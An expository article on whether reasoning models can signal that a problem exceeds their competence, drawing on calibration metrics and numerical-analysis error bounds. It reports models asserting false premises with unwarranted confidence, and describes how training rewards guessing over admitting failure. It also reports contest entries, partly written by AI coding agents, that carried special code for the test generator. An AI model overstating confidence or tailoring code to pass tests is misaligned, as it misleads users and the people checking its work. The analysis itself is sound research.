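# Can reasoning models report reliably that a problem is beyond their competence?

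## What does it mean for a model to work beyond its competence?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Such models now solve open research problems in mathematics, but they also give fluent, confident answers to problems they cannot solve. Numerical software has a similar problem, because a program that solves equations approximately will print a number whether or not it is accurate. Numerical analysts guard against this with tools such as computable limits on the error and measures of how much small changes in a problem's data affect its solution. Whether reasoning models can have comparable tools depends first on what "beyond its competence" means and on how to judge a warning.

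*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, early 2026) presents ten questions that came from the research of eleven mathematicians and whose answers had never been made public. One concerns the $\Phi^4_3$ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Shifting every field by a fixed smooth function produces a second distribution. The task is to decide whether the two distributions are equivalent, meaning that they give probability zero to the same events. They are not equivalent, because some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other.

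Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, put this question three times to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model, and it answered "equivalent" each time. In one derivation, the model starts by asserting that the $\Phi^4_3$ measure is equivalent to the Gaussian free field, a much simpler distribution, and calls this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The rest of the derivation is short and valid. A Gaussian measure of this kind is equivalent to its own shift by a smooth function, so the equivalence of the $\Phi^4_3$ measure and its shift would follow from the opening claim. But that claim is false in three dimensions, and the model gives no proof or citation for it and expresses no doubt.

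The strongest models of late 2026 do this far less. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to prove statements that recent papers had refuted. The model claimed a proof in none of its 168 responses; it called the statement false in 77 and said it could not prove it in 91. On a companion set of questions with a definite final answer, the model presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. This result covers only wrong answers, however. If the model also called many of its correct answers guesses, the label would be much less useful for identifying errors.

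Training gives a reason to expect unwarranted confidence. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training program gives the model a problem whose answer it can check, samples several attempts and scores each one, say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. One common version, which Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, set out, then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

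$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_g$ is the reward of attempt $g$. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive $A_g$ become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Under the simple 1-or-0 reward, an admission of failure gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of success gets 0.05 on average, so training favours guessing over admitting failure. A correct final answer gets the full reward even if it rests on a false step. Developers can also reward other behaviour, as Yang and colleagues did when they rewarded correct forecasts of success.

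### Measuring competence

The workable definition of competence on a problem is a success rate, meaning the share of $K$ attempts that succeed when the model has the same compute budget and tools each time. A problem is beyond the model's competence if this rate falls below a stated threshold. Fifty per cent is a natural threshold, but it is a convention rather than a property of the model or the problem.

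Yang and colleagues drew the line between solvable and unsolvable questions differently in two subjects. They sampled five answers per question. In mathematics, they counted a question as solvable if at least one answer was right. In multiple-choice science, they required at least three right answers, because a guess has a fair chance of being correct. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in five is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, while the chance of three or more is 16%. The same problem would therefore usually count as within the model's competence under the first rule and beyond it under the second. Five attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For a problem with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points.

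The definition should include the model's computing budget and tools because they also affect which problems it can solve. Dekoninck and colleagues now let every model run Python and the algebra system SageMath, and they warn that prompts, tool limits and failed calls to a provider's servers can change measured performance substantially. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the company's October 2026 release of new mathematics took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of problems solved, wholly or in part, at 372 out of about 4,000 attempted. With a budget of three minutes, many of the 372 would presumably have remained unsolved.

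### Four kinds of failure

A model can give a wrong answer for several reasons, and a user needs a different warning for each. In the simplest case, the model cannot solve the problem. This seems to be the case for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the $\Phi^4_3$ question, which it failed in all three attempts, though three attempts are few. The user then needs to know that the model has found no solution and that a stronger system or a person should take over. Models often don't give this warning. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which uses Countdown puzzles (reach a target number by combining given ones), models attempt puzzles that are beyond them instead of declining.

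A model can also slip on a problem that it usually solves. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, draw a related distinction between decisive failure on a task and performance that looks adequate but fails under minor variations. Research on models' internal activations similarly separates near misses from capability gaps. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes what may have been a slip. A sign error invalidated the argument of one AI-written manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, and OpenAI withdrew all three. This was a slip only if the model usually gets that problem right, which one manuscript cannot show. The right response to a slip is to try again or check the steps. In the experiment in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), for example, two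 experts confirmed 26 errors across three runs, and the model then retried each of those proofs with a summary of the error to avoid, but without seeing the human proof.

Sometimes the model lacks a fact. More thinking will not reveal what is in a paper the model has never seen, and may lead it to invent the content. On another of the *First Proof* questions, several runs cited lemmas that do not exist. A useful warning in this case identifies what someone should look up. A missing fact can be hard to distinguish from a failure of reasoning. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, models recommend walking to a nearby destination even when the car needs to be there, as at a car wash. Their average accuracy on questions of this type was 40%. They have the relevant fact but do not use it, so looking it up would not help.

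Finally, the question may have no answer as posed, as when a user asks for a proof of a false statement. The correct response is to reject the question. *BrokenMath* (2025) shows that a model's willingness to attempt a proof can be weak evidence that the statement is provable. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would try to prove a false theorem on request, and when the researchers asked it to prove the opposite, it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases.

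A model that solves problems well may still be poor at rejecting false statements. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.0% on Dekoninck and colleagues' final-answer questions and 39.8% on their false statements. On the false statements, a model earns three points for calling the statement false, two for admitting it can't prove the statement or for openly changing it, one for correcting it without saying so, and none for claiming a proof. A program that always said it couldn't prove the statement would score 66.7%, and no open model scored higher than that.

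A report of "40% confident" with no explanation fits all four cases equally well, so even if the number is accurate, the user may not know what to do next.

### Where a warning could come from

A warning signal is anything a system computes or reports at answer time to show that an answer is unreliable. The source that takes the least computation is what the model says, either a stated confidence such as "80%" or an abstention, which means declining to answer or reporting that no solution was found. Researchers can also sample the model repeatedly, on the theory that answers that vary are suspect. They can examine the probabilities the model computes for each word, or use a small classifier called a probe to read its internal activations. Finally, a verifier, which is a separate program or second model, can judge whether an answer or a step is correct.

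Yang and colleagues compared several of these on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, using a score that averages performance on solvable and unsolvable questions, where 1 is perfect prediction. Untrained methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57. Agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78, and the lowest word-level probability in a single answer scored 0.76. In a related comparison, a trained probe that read the question scored 0.71. Using an attempt evidently improves prediction, but the model has to generate the attempt first.

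Some of these would have failed in the $\Phi^4_3$ case, because the wording was confident and the three samples agreed with each other. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built an outside check for unsupported premises. A program searches the proof for phrases like "well-known" or "standard argument", and a second model judges whether the proof relies on that sentence without supporting it. They ran the check on eight proofs, covering three of the ten questions. By their own reading, all eight contained such a premise. The second model confirmed five flags, all correctly, but these covered only four of the proofs. The other four proofs misapplied a real theorem or technique without using any phrase that would give the problem away. Because the sample included no sound proofs, the test could not show how often the tool would flag one.

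Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, provides a stricter check. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the October results. Such a certificate establishes that the proof of the formal statement is valid, but people must still confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

### Scoring a warning signal

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. With each answer it gives a confidence $p_i$, and afterwards a grader records $y_i = 1$ for a correct answer and $y_i = 0$ for a wrong one. The confidences show good calibration if they match the frequencies, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into $B$ groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and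 averages the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Model A gives every answer a confidence of 60%, and 60% of its answers are right, so its calibration error is zero. But its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For Model A every pair is a tie, so the probability is 0.5, which is what random confidence scores would give on average.

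Model B attaches 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a user can use its confidence to decide which answers to accept. Selective prediction means answering only when the signal passes a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, Model B answers half the questions, and that share is its coverage. Its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers, is 5 in 50, or 10%. The five wrong answers it gives are missed warnings, and the 15 right answers it withholds are false alarms.

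Model C makes the same split with inflated numbers, 99% for the first fifty answers and 90% for the rest. The thresholds in the table are 50% for Model A, 80% for Model B and 95% for Model C.

| | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination | Coverage | Selective risk | Missed warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 100% | 40% | 40 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 15 |
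| Model C | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 15 |

Model C has the worst calibration and Brier score of the three, but with a suitable threshold it warns exactly as well as Model B. A developer who has some graded examples can correct its stated confidence by relabelling 99% as 90% and 90% as 30%, but no relabelling can help Model A. Discrimination, which is needed to decide which answers to trust, is therefore harder to add than calibration. A user who must weigh consequences against probabilities needs calibration as well.

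Yang and colleagues found something close to Model A in practice when they trained one version of Qwen3-4B to predict which mathematics problems it could solve. It chose to attempt 82.4% of them, close to the true solvable share of 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. Attempting every problem would have been right 81.8% of the time. General disclaimers have the same weakness. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI cautioned that some of the results without a formal proof might contain errors. The warning was correct, but readers couldn't use it to identify the three manuscripts with the sign error.

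False alarms are also a problem because people must spend time investigating them, and an outside check can raise one by misreading a sound answer. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, an AI judge marked three correct proofs as wrong because they left out a case that the human proof covered but the proposition did not require. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an objection that reviewers had to withdraw. Software had dropped an overbar while extracting the text from a PDF, which changed the probability of failure in a formula to the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the proof used the original.

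### Three tests

All these scores describe a signal only on the questions used to compute them. A distribution shift is a difference between the problems used to tune a signal and the problems it is later used on. For example, someone might choose a threshold on school competition questions and then use it to sort answers to research questions.

Any proposed warning therefore has to pass three tests. First, a system must be able to compute it without the true answer. The success rate that defines competence fails this test, as do the calibration error and the Brier score, which are used to evaluate a signal after the answers are known. Second, the warning must separate right answers from wrong ones. Model A's 60% is available at answer time but fails this test. Third, the warning must still work when the problems change. If Model B moves to harder questions and only half of its 90% answers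 are right, the same threshold gives a selective risk of 50% where the user expected 10%, and the user can't detect the change from the confidence numbers alone.

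## How does a numerical program estimate its own error?

A program that solves equations or computes an integral has to judge its error without knowing the true answer. It can report an error bound, which is a proven upper limit on the error for every problem that meets certain conditions, or an error estimate, which is usually close to the actual error but can be badly wrong. The program prints either one as a single number, so the user has to find out which kind it is.

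### Forward error, backward error and residual

Consider two equations in two unknowns:

$$x_1 + x_2 = 2, \qquad x_1 + 1.0001\,x_2 = 2.0001$$

In matrix notation this is $Ax = b$, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.0001 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2.0001 \end{pmatrix}$$

The true solution is $x = (1, 1)$. Suppose a program returns the candidate $\tilde{x} = (2, 0)$ instead.

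The forward error is the distance between the candidate and the true solution. It can be measured with the maximum norm, written $\|\cdot\|$, which is the largest absolute value among a vector's entries. Here $x - \tilde{x} = (-1, 1)$, so the forward error is 1. The true solution also has norm 1, so the relative error is 1, or 100%.

The program can't compute this number, because it doesn't have $x$. But it can put the candidate into the equations. The left-hand sides come to 2 and 2, while the right-hand sides are 2 and 2.0001. The residual is the part left over:

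$$r = b - A\tilde{x} = (0,\ 0.0001)$$

Its size relative to $b$ is about 0.00005. Judged by its residual alone, the candidate looks excellent.

The candidate $(2, 0)$ exactly solves a slightly different system, whose right-hand side is $(2, 2)$. The backward error is the smallest relative change in the data that would make the candidate exactly right. If only $b$ may change, the backward error equals the relative residual. Here the backward error is very small, but the candidate is still far from the solution of the original system.

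A small backward error is reassuring only if the nearby problem that the computed answer solves exactly is one the user could have meant. If a matrix is symmetric for physical reasons, for instance, a nearby matrix that is not symmetric describes no possible system. Higham and Higham (1992), in *Backward Error and Condition of Structured Linear Systems*, pointed out that the usual definitions of backward error ignore most kinds of structure in the matrix. They redefined it so that the changed matrix must keep the structure of the original.

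### The condition number

The two equations describe lines that are almost parallel, so a tiny shift of one line moves the crossing point a long way. This is why a change of 0.0001 in $b$ moves the solution from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$. The condition number measures this sensitivity. It is the largest factor by which a problem can magnify a small relative change in its data into a relative change in its solution. Alan Turing introduced the term in 1948.

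For a linear system, the condition number also connects the residual to the error. Since $Ax = b$,

$$A(x - \tilde{x}) = b - A\tilde{x} = r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x - \tilde{x} = A^{-1}r$$

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. It follows that $\|x - \tilde{x}\| \le \|A^{-1}\|\,\|r\|$. In the same way, $b = Ax$ gives $\|b\| \le \|A\|\,\|x\|$. Combining the two inequalities gives

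$$\frac{\|x - \tilde{x}\|}{\|x\|} \;\le\; \|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|\;\frac{\|r\|}{\|b\|}$$

The relative error is at most the relative residual times $\kappa = \|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|$, the condition number of the matrix $A$. This is an a posteriori error bound, meaning that a program computes it from the answer it has obtained.

With the maximum norm, the norm of a matrix is the largest row sum of absolute values. For the example,

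$$A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10001 & -10000 \\ -10000 & 10000 \end{pmatrix}$$

so $\|A\| = 2.0001$, $\|A^{-1}\| = 20001$ and $\kappa$ is about 40,000. Multiplying by the relative residual of 0.00005 gives a bound of about 2. In other words, the relative error could be as large as 200%, and the user should not trust a single digit of the candidate. The residual alone gave no hint of this.

The bound can also be large when the error is small. The candidate $(0.9999, 1)$ leaves the residual $(0.0001, 0.0001)$, which has the same size as before, so its bound is also about 2, but its actual error is only 0.0001. The bound has to cover the worst residual of a given size, and the size alone doesn't show whether the actual error is large or small. When $\kappa$ is close to 1, the relative residual closely approximates the relative error, because the relative error is also at least the relative residual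 divided by $\kappa$.

### A sensitive problem or a bad algorithm

The condition number is a property of the problem, whatever algorithm is used to solve it. If the entry 2.0001 came from a measurement accurate to 0.0001, no algorithm could determine whether $(1, 1)$ or $(2, 0)$ was the better answer. Algorithms differ in their stability. A backward stable algorithm always has a backward error about the size of the computer's rounding errors, which means it returns the exact solution of a problem very close to the one it received. Standard arithmetic carries about 16 digits, and a condition number of 40,000 can reduce the accuracy by between four and five digits, so a stable algorithm would solve the example correctly to about 11 digits.

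An unstable algorithm can fail on a problem that is not sensitive at all:

$$10^{-20}x_1 + x_2 = 1, \qquad x_1 + x_2 = 2$$

The solution is extremely close to $(1, 1)$ and the condition number is about 4. The elimination method taught in schools subtracts $10^{20}$ times the first equation from the second. With 16 digits, the computer rounds both $1 - 10^{20}$ and $2 - 10^{20}$ to $-10^{20}$, losing the original 1 and 2 from the second equation. The program then finds $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = 0$, a relative error of 1. If it swaps the two equations first, it gets $(1, 1)$.

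This time the residual reveals the error, because the answer $(0, 1)$ misses the second equation by 1, half the size of $b$. Together, the residual and the condition number help a user find the cause. A large residual suggests that the algorithm is at fault and a better one would help. If the residual is small but the condition number is large, the likely cause is the problem itself, and the remedy is more accurate data or arithmetic with more digits.

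### What the bound costs

To use the bound, a program needs $\|A^{-1}\|$, and computing the inverse takes more work than solving the system. Most software therefore estimates the condition number. According to Nicholas Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, an estimate within a factor of 10 is usually good enough, and a fast estimate usually takes about a tenth of the work of the exact calculation.

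However, fast estimates can't always be right. Demmel, Diament and Malajovich (2001), in *On the Complexity of Computing Error Bounds*, proved under some technical assumptions that computing even a coarse error bound takes at least as much work as testing whether the product of two matrices is zero. Computer scientists conjecture that this test is as hard as multiplying the matrices. Any estimator that is asymptotically faster than every such test must therefore be wrong for some matrices, by a factor that grows at least exponentially with the size of the matrix or the number of bits in its entries. The theorem does not show that such matrices are common, and the popular estimators remain in use because their results are rarely misleading. But a program that relies on one has only an estimate of its error, not a proven bound.

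A program can get a real guarantee if it does more work. In a paper on verified bounds for condition numbers, Rump starts from an approximate inverse $R$, which any ordinary method may supply. The program then computes an upper limit $\alpha$ on the norm of $I - RA$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It uses interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every number so that rounding errors cannot escape. If $\alpha$ is below 1, then $A$ has an inverse and

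$$\frac{\|R\|}{1+\alpha} \;\le\; \|A^{-1}\| \;\le\; \frac{\|R\|}{1-\alpha}$$

In the example, suppose the approximate inverse has 10000.9 in its top left corner instead of 10001 and is otherwise exact. Then $\alpha = 0.2$, and the program can bound $\|A^{-1}\|$ between about 16,667 and 25,001, where the true value is 20,001. If the corner entry were 10000, an error of only one part in ten thousand, $\alpha$ would be 2 and the program could not report a bound. This abstention is useful because a poor approximate inverse leads to no bound rather than a false one, and the check requires no prior assumption about how sensitive the matrix is. In standard arithmetic, the check usually succeeds for condition numbers up to roughly $10^{16}$.

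### Finding where the error is

In many problems the unknown is a function, such as the temperature at every point of a metal plate. A finite element program divides the plate into small pieces and approximates the function by a simple polynomial on each. *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations* (Chamoin and Legoll, 2021) contrasts two kinds of error analysis. An a priori analysis comes before the computation and predicts how fast the error will shrink as the pieces get smaller. Its formula contains the unknown exact solution, so the program can't evaluate it. Where people can estimate its value, the result is usually far larger than the actual error. An a posteriori analysis uses the computed solution and its residual.

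For the steady heat-flow problems that Chamoin and Legoll treat, the error and the residual have exactly the same size when measured in suitable norms. The residual's norm involves infinitely many test functions, so the program has to bound it indirectly. Chamoin and Legoll call an estimate guaranteed if it is never smaller than the true error. They also want the estimate to break down into contributions from the separate pieces, so that the program can use adaptive refinement, which divides only the pieces with the largest contributions.

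Part of the error in one place can come from somewhere else on the plate, so the piece with the largest error is not always the one to refine. Estimating the error can also take so much computation that solving the whole problem again with smaller pieces would take less.

### Adaptive quadrature

Quadrature, the numerical computation of integrals, shows adaptive refinement in its simplest form. A program computes an integral twice, at different levels of accuracy, and uses the difference to estimate its error. The difference replaces a residual because the program has no equation in which to substitute a candidate value.

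Simpson's rule evaluates a function $f$ at the two ends and the midpoint $m$ of an interval and integrates the parabola through these three points:

$$S[a,b] = \frac{b-a}{6}\,\bigl(f(a) + 4f(m) + f(b)\bigr)$$

This is the coarse value $C$. Applying the rule to each half of the interval and adding the results gives a fine value $F$, which uses five points. The program estimates the error as $|F - C|$. If the estimate is below the user's tolerance, it returns $F$. Otherwise it cuts the interval in half and repeats the procedure on both halves. Gonnet (2010), in *A Review of Error Estimation in Adaptive Quadrature*, counts more than 20 published algorithms of this general type. Some keep a list of all intervals and always split the one with the largest estimate, until the sum of the estimates is below the tolerance.

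Take the integral of $\sqrt{x}$ from 0 to 1, which is 2/3, with a tolerance of 0.001. The coarse value is 0.6381 and the fine value 0.6565, so the estimate is 0.0185 and the program splits the interval. On the right half the new estimate is only 0.00003. On the left half, where the curve rises steeply from zero, it is 0.0065. The program therefore leaves the right half alone and keeps splitting at the left end:

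| Splits | Leftmost interval | Estimate there | Total estimate | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.0185 | 0.0185 | 0.0101 |
| 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0.0065 | 0.0066 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0 to 1/4 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0 to 1/8 | 0.00082 | 0.00086 | 0.00045 |

After three splits and 17 function values, the total error estimate is below the tolerance. The true error is about half the estimate. The program would have needed 33 function values to use the left end's spacing everywhere.

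The same integral becomes difficult with a much stricter tolerance. In *Adaptive Quadrature*, Gander and Gautschi (2000) ran MATLAB's integration routine `quad` on it, requesting an error below $10^{-8}$. After 800 function values, the routine returned a number correct to only six digits and printed a warning that it had reached its limit on repeated splitting and that a singularity was likely. The warning correctly identified the cause, since the slope of $\sqrt{x}$ is infinite at zero.

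The difference $|F - C|$ usually overestimates the error in $F$. Gonnet explains that for a sufficiently smooth function it is about 15 times the true error. An early algorithm by William McKeeman, which cut each interval into three, overestimated the error by a factor of 80, and a later version could do so by a factor of as much as 5,764,800. Overestimating is cautious, but it makes the program refine results that are already good enough. In 1969 James Lyness proposed dividing the difference by 15, which makes the estimate accurate for smooth functions. But for $\sqrt{x}$ on the whole interval, the estimate is then 0.0012, while the true error is 0.0101, about eight times as large. Dividing by 15 reduces false alarms but makes missed warnings more likely.

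### The saturation assumption

For the difference between two approximations to say anything about the error, the fine one has to be better. Numerical analysts call this the saturation assumption. If $I$ is the true integral, it requires

$$|I - F| \le \beta\,|I - C| \qquad \text{for some } \beta < 1$$

The distance from $I$ to $C$ is at most the distance from $I$ to $F$ plus the distance from $F$ to $C$. Therefore

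$$|I - C| \;\le\; |I - F| + |F - C| \;\le\; \beta\,|I - C| + |F - C|$$

and moving the first term on the right to the left-hand side gives

$$|I - C| \;\le\; \frac{|F - C|}{1 - \beta}$$

Suppose the error in the fine value $F$ is at most $\beta$ times the error in the coarse value $C$, with $\beta < 1$. Then the coarse error is at most $|F - C|/(1 - \beta)$, and the fine error is at most $\beta$ times that bound. For smooth functions and Simpson's rule, $\beta$ is about 1/16, so the fine error is at most about $|F - C|/15$, which is Lyness's correction. For $\sqrt{x}$ on the whole interval, $\beta$ is about 0.35. The bound weakens as $\beta$ approaches 1, and at 0.99 the coarse error could be a hundred times $|F - C|$.

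The derivation is sound, but the program can't calculate $\beta$ without the true integral. Many error estimates for differential equations rely on the same assumption. *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* (2024) uses it to estimate the error in a single quantity of interest, such as the force on a wing. Its authors know of no general way to verify the assumption for such quantities. They cite proofs for particular equations and two works showing that it can fail.

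Some versions require the assumption to hold only once the computation is fine enough. In *A posteriori error analysis for a boundary element method* (2013), it applies to all grids with a spacing below some value $h_0$, but the assumption doesn't specify that value. *ZZ-type aposteriori error estimators for adaptive boundary element methods on a curve* (2013) describes the assumption as essentially equivalent to the method having reached its asymptotic regime, the stage at which errors shrink at their predicted rate. A program that has not yet captured the main features of a problem has not reached that stage, so its error estimate is least trustworthy at that point, which is also when the user most needs a warning.

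### How the estimate can be wrong

A simple function defeats the estimate completely. Let

$$f(x) = 1 + \sin^2(4\pi x) \qquad \text{on } [0, 1]$$

The coarse Simpson rule uses the points 0, 1/2 and 1, and the fine rule adds 1/4 and 3/4. The sine is zero at all five points, so every sampled value is 1 and both rules give exactly 1. The estimated error is therefore 0, and the program stops. The true integral is 1.5. Both results are equally wrong, so $\beta$ is 1 and the saturation assumption fails.

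With nine points instead of five, Simpson's rule would have given 1.67, and the difference would have exposed the problem. But adding points only changes which functions the error estimate misses. For example, $1 + \sin^2(8\pi x)$ also has an integral of 1.5, but it equals 1 at all nine points.

This holds for any deterministic program that only evaluates the function, however it selects the points. Suppose the program evaluates $f$ at $n$ points and then prints an answer and an error estimate. Let $g$ be a function that is zero at those points and positive elsewhere. If the user submits $f + cg$ for some number $c$, the first value is the same as before, so the program picks the same second point, and so on until it prints the same answer and error estimate. But the true integral has changed by $c$ times the integral of $g$, and the user can make $c$ as large as they like. So no finite limit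 on the error computed from the samples can be correct for every function.

*The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms* (Clancy, Ding and colleagues, 2013) gives two functions of this kind for MATLAB's `quad`, with the tolerance set to $10^{-14}$. The first consists of spikes between the routine's sample points. Its integral is about 0.3694, but `quad` returned 0. The second looks ordinary, but the coarse and fine Simpson values agree exactly on each of the routine's three starting intervals. Its integral is about 0.1925, but `quad` returned about 0.1733.

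People designed these functions to make routines fail, so they don't show how often a routine fails in ordinary use. Clancy and colleagues quote a 1983 article by Lyness, who estimated that failures probably occur in 1 to 5% of problems and added that there was no straightforward way to predict which ones. Errors can also spread when one routine relies on another. The documentation of the NAG Library, a commercial collection of numerical routines, advises caution when computing a double integral by nesting one automatic routine inside another. The inner routine's small, irregular errors give the outer routine a jagged function that is hard to integrate.

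Choosing the points at random partly solves this problem, because nobody can design a function around points that the program has not yet picked. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) argue similarly in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that any fixed choice of test vectors fails for some matrix, while many randomized methods can have a failure probability as low as $10^{-10}$ with little extra computation. A program that uses random points to compute an integral must still assume something about the function. If the function is zero except on a spike that occupies a thousandth of the interval, 100 random points all miss the spike about 90% of the time.

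The same limit applies to testing the software itself. In 2026 GPU MODE, a community of programmers, held a competition for fast QR factorization, which splits a matrix into two simpler factors. Some participants used AI coding agents. The organizers ran each entry on 34 test cases and checked two residuals, one for how well the factors reproduced the matrix and one for a property the first factor should have. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports how the top five entries did on 1,050 more cases from the organizers' own generator, with the same checker. All five had passed the competition's tests, but each failed at least three of the new cases. The winner failed 155 and the worst entry 357, while the organizers' slower reference program failed none. Four of the five entries contained special code for the kinds of matrix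 the generator produced.

The residuals exposed the failures as soon as someone computed them for the new matrices. But it would be a mistake to treat good residuals on 34 matrices as evidence about the next one. As Fountoulakis and colleagues note, an error bound covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, which no set of tests can do.

### Restoring a guarantee

A guarantee becomes possible if the user rules out some functions in advance. The trapezoidal rule, which joins $n$ equally spaced points with straight lines, provides an example. On the interval from 0 to 1 its error is at most

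$$\frac{\text{Var}(f')}{8(n-1)^2}$$

where $\text{Var}(f')$ is the total amount by which the slope of $f$ rises and falls. A user who can promise that this total is below some number can work out how many points to use. But such a promise is hard to give, and the program does the same amount of work for an easy function as for a hard one.

Clancy and colleagues ask for a different promise. Let $G$ be the average distance between the slope of $f$ and the slope of the straight line joining its two ends. They require

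$$\text{Var}(f') \le \tau\, G$$

for a number $\tau$ that the user sets. Multiplying $f$ by a constant changes both sides equally, so the condition does not limit how large the function is. It limits how spiky it is, and $1/\tau$ is roughly the width of the narrowest spike that the program must detect. Mathematicians call a set with this scaling property a cone.

The program can now estimate $G$ from its samples. Let $G_n$ be the same average for the straight-line approximation through the $n$ points. Clancy and colleagues prove that $G - G_n$ is at most $\text{Var}(f')/(2n-2)$, which the promise limits to $\tau G/(2n-2)$. Solving for $G$ gives an upper limit on $G$, hence on $\text{Var}(f')$, and finally on the error:

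$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{\tau\, G_n}{4(n-1)(2n-2-\tau)}$$

The program can compute everything on the right-hand side. It adds points until this bound is below the tolerance.

For the function $1 + \sin^2(4\pi x)$, $\text{Var}(f')$ is $64\pi$ and $G$ is 8, so the guarantee holds if $\tau$ is at least $8\pi$, or about 25.1. The error bound is valid only if $\tau$ is below $2n - 2$, which is 8 for five points, so five points could not have supported a guarantee for this function. With $\tau$ set to 26, the algorithm starts with 15 points and the proof covers the function, but the algorithm may need up to about 350 points to bring the error below 0.001.

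Clancy and colleagues tested their algorithm on 10,000 random functions, each with a single, often very narrow bump, and required an error below $10^{-8}$. They compared it with three routines available for MATLAB in 2013.

| Program | Correct, no warning | Correct, with a warning | Wrong, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their algorithm, $\tau = 10$ | 25% | under 1% | 75% |
| Their algorithm, $\tau = 100$ | 56% | 2% | 42% |
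| Their algorithm, $\tau = 1000$ | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| `quad` | 8% | – | 92% |
| `integral` | 19% | – | 81% |
| Chebfun | 29% | – | 71% |

The bumps were a deliberately hard test, so the failure rates of the three standard routines are a poor guide to everyday use. The new algorithm was correct for every function that satisfied the promise and produced no warning, as the proof requires. But when a function broke the promise, the algorithm usually failed without warning. The warnings it did give came when it reached its limit of ten million points, and its answers in those cases were correct.

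Guarantees of this kind exist for other restricted classes of functions too. *Refined Gauss–Lobatto bounds for odd-order convexity* (2026) proves an error bound for functions that satisfy 7-convexity, a shape condition related to ordinary convexity. In one of its examples, an adaptive Simpson routine came much closer to the true integral than the method with the proven bound, although it used many more function values. An answer without a guarantee can therefore be more accurate than one with a guarantee.

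### Three ingredients of a guarantee

Every guarantee described here combines a residual, a stability constant and an assumption about the class of problems. The program can compute the residual, or a substitute such as the difference between two rules' results, without knowing the true answer.

The stability constant converts that measurement into a limit on the error. For linear systems it is the condition number, and for a pair of quadrature rules it is $1/(1-\beta)$. Without a finite constant, even a residual of zero puts no limit on the error. If the entry 1.0001 in the first example were exactly 1 and the right-hand side were $(2, 2)$, then $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(1000, -998)$ would all satisfy the equations exactly. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, describes a similar situation for equations that govern shock waves in gases. They can have several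 mathematical solutions, and a further condition has to select the only one that is physically relevant. He also considers neural networks trained to solve differential equations by making a residual small. Two equally natural ways of writing the residual for heat flow can differ in stability. He can prove that the network's answers converge to the true solution for one of them, but no such proof appears to be available for the other.

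The assumption about the class of problems excludes cases in which the residual or the constant would give a misleading error estimate. A program can check this assumption only to the extent that it can examine the problem. A matrix is a finite list of numbers, so Rump's method can examine all of it and confirm that an inverse exists. A function on an interval has infinitely many values, and the program evaluates only some of them. Clancy and colleagues' algorithm tests its assumption against these samples, and if they show that $\tau$ is too small, it raises $\tau$ and continues. But even if the samples are consistent with the assumption, the function may violate it between the sample points.

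## Can the correctness of reasoning be checked like a residual?

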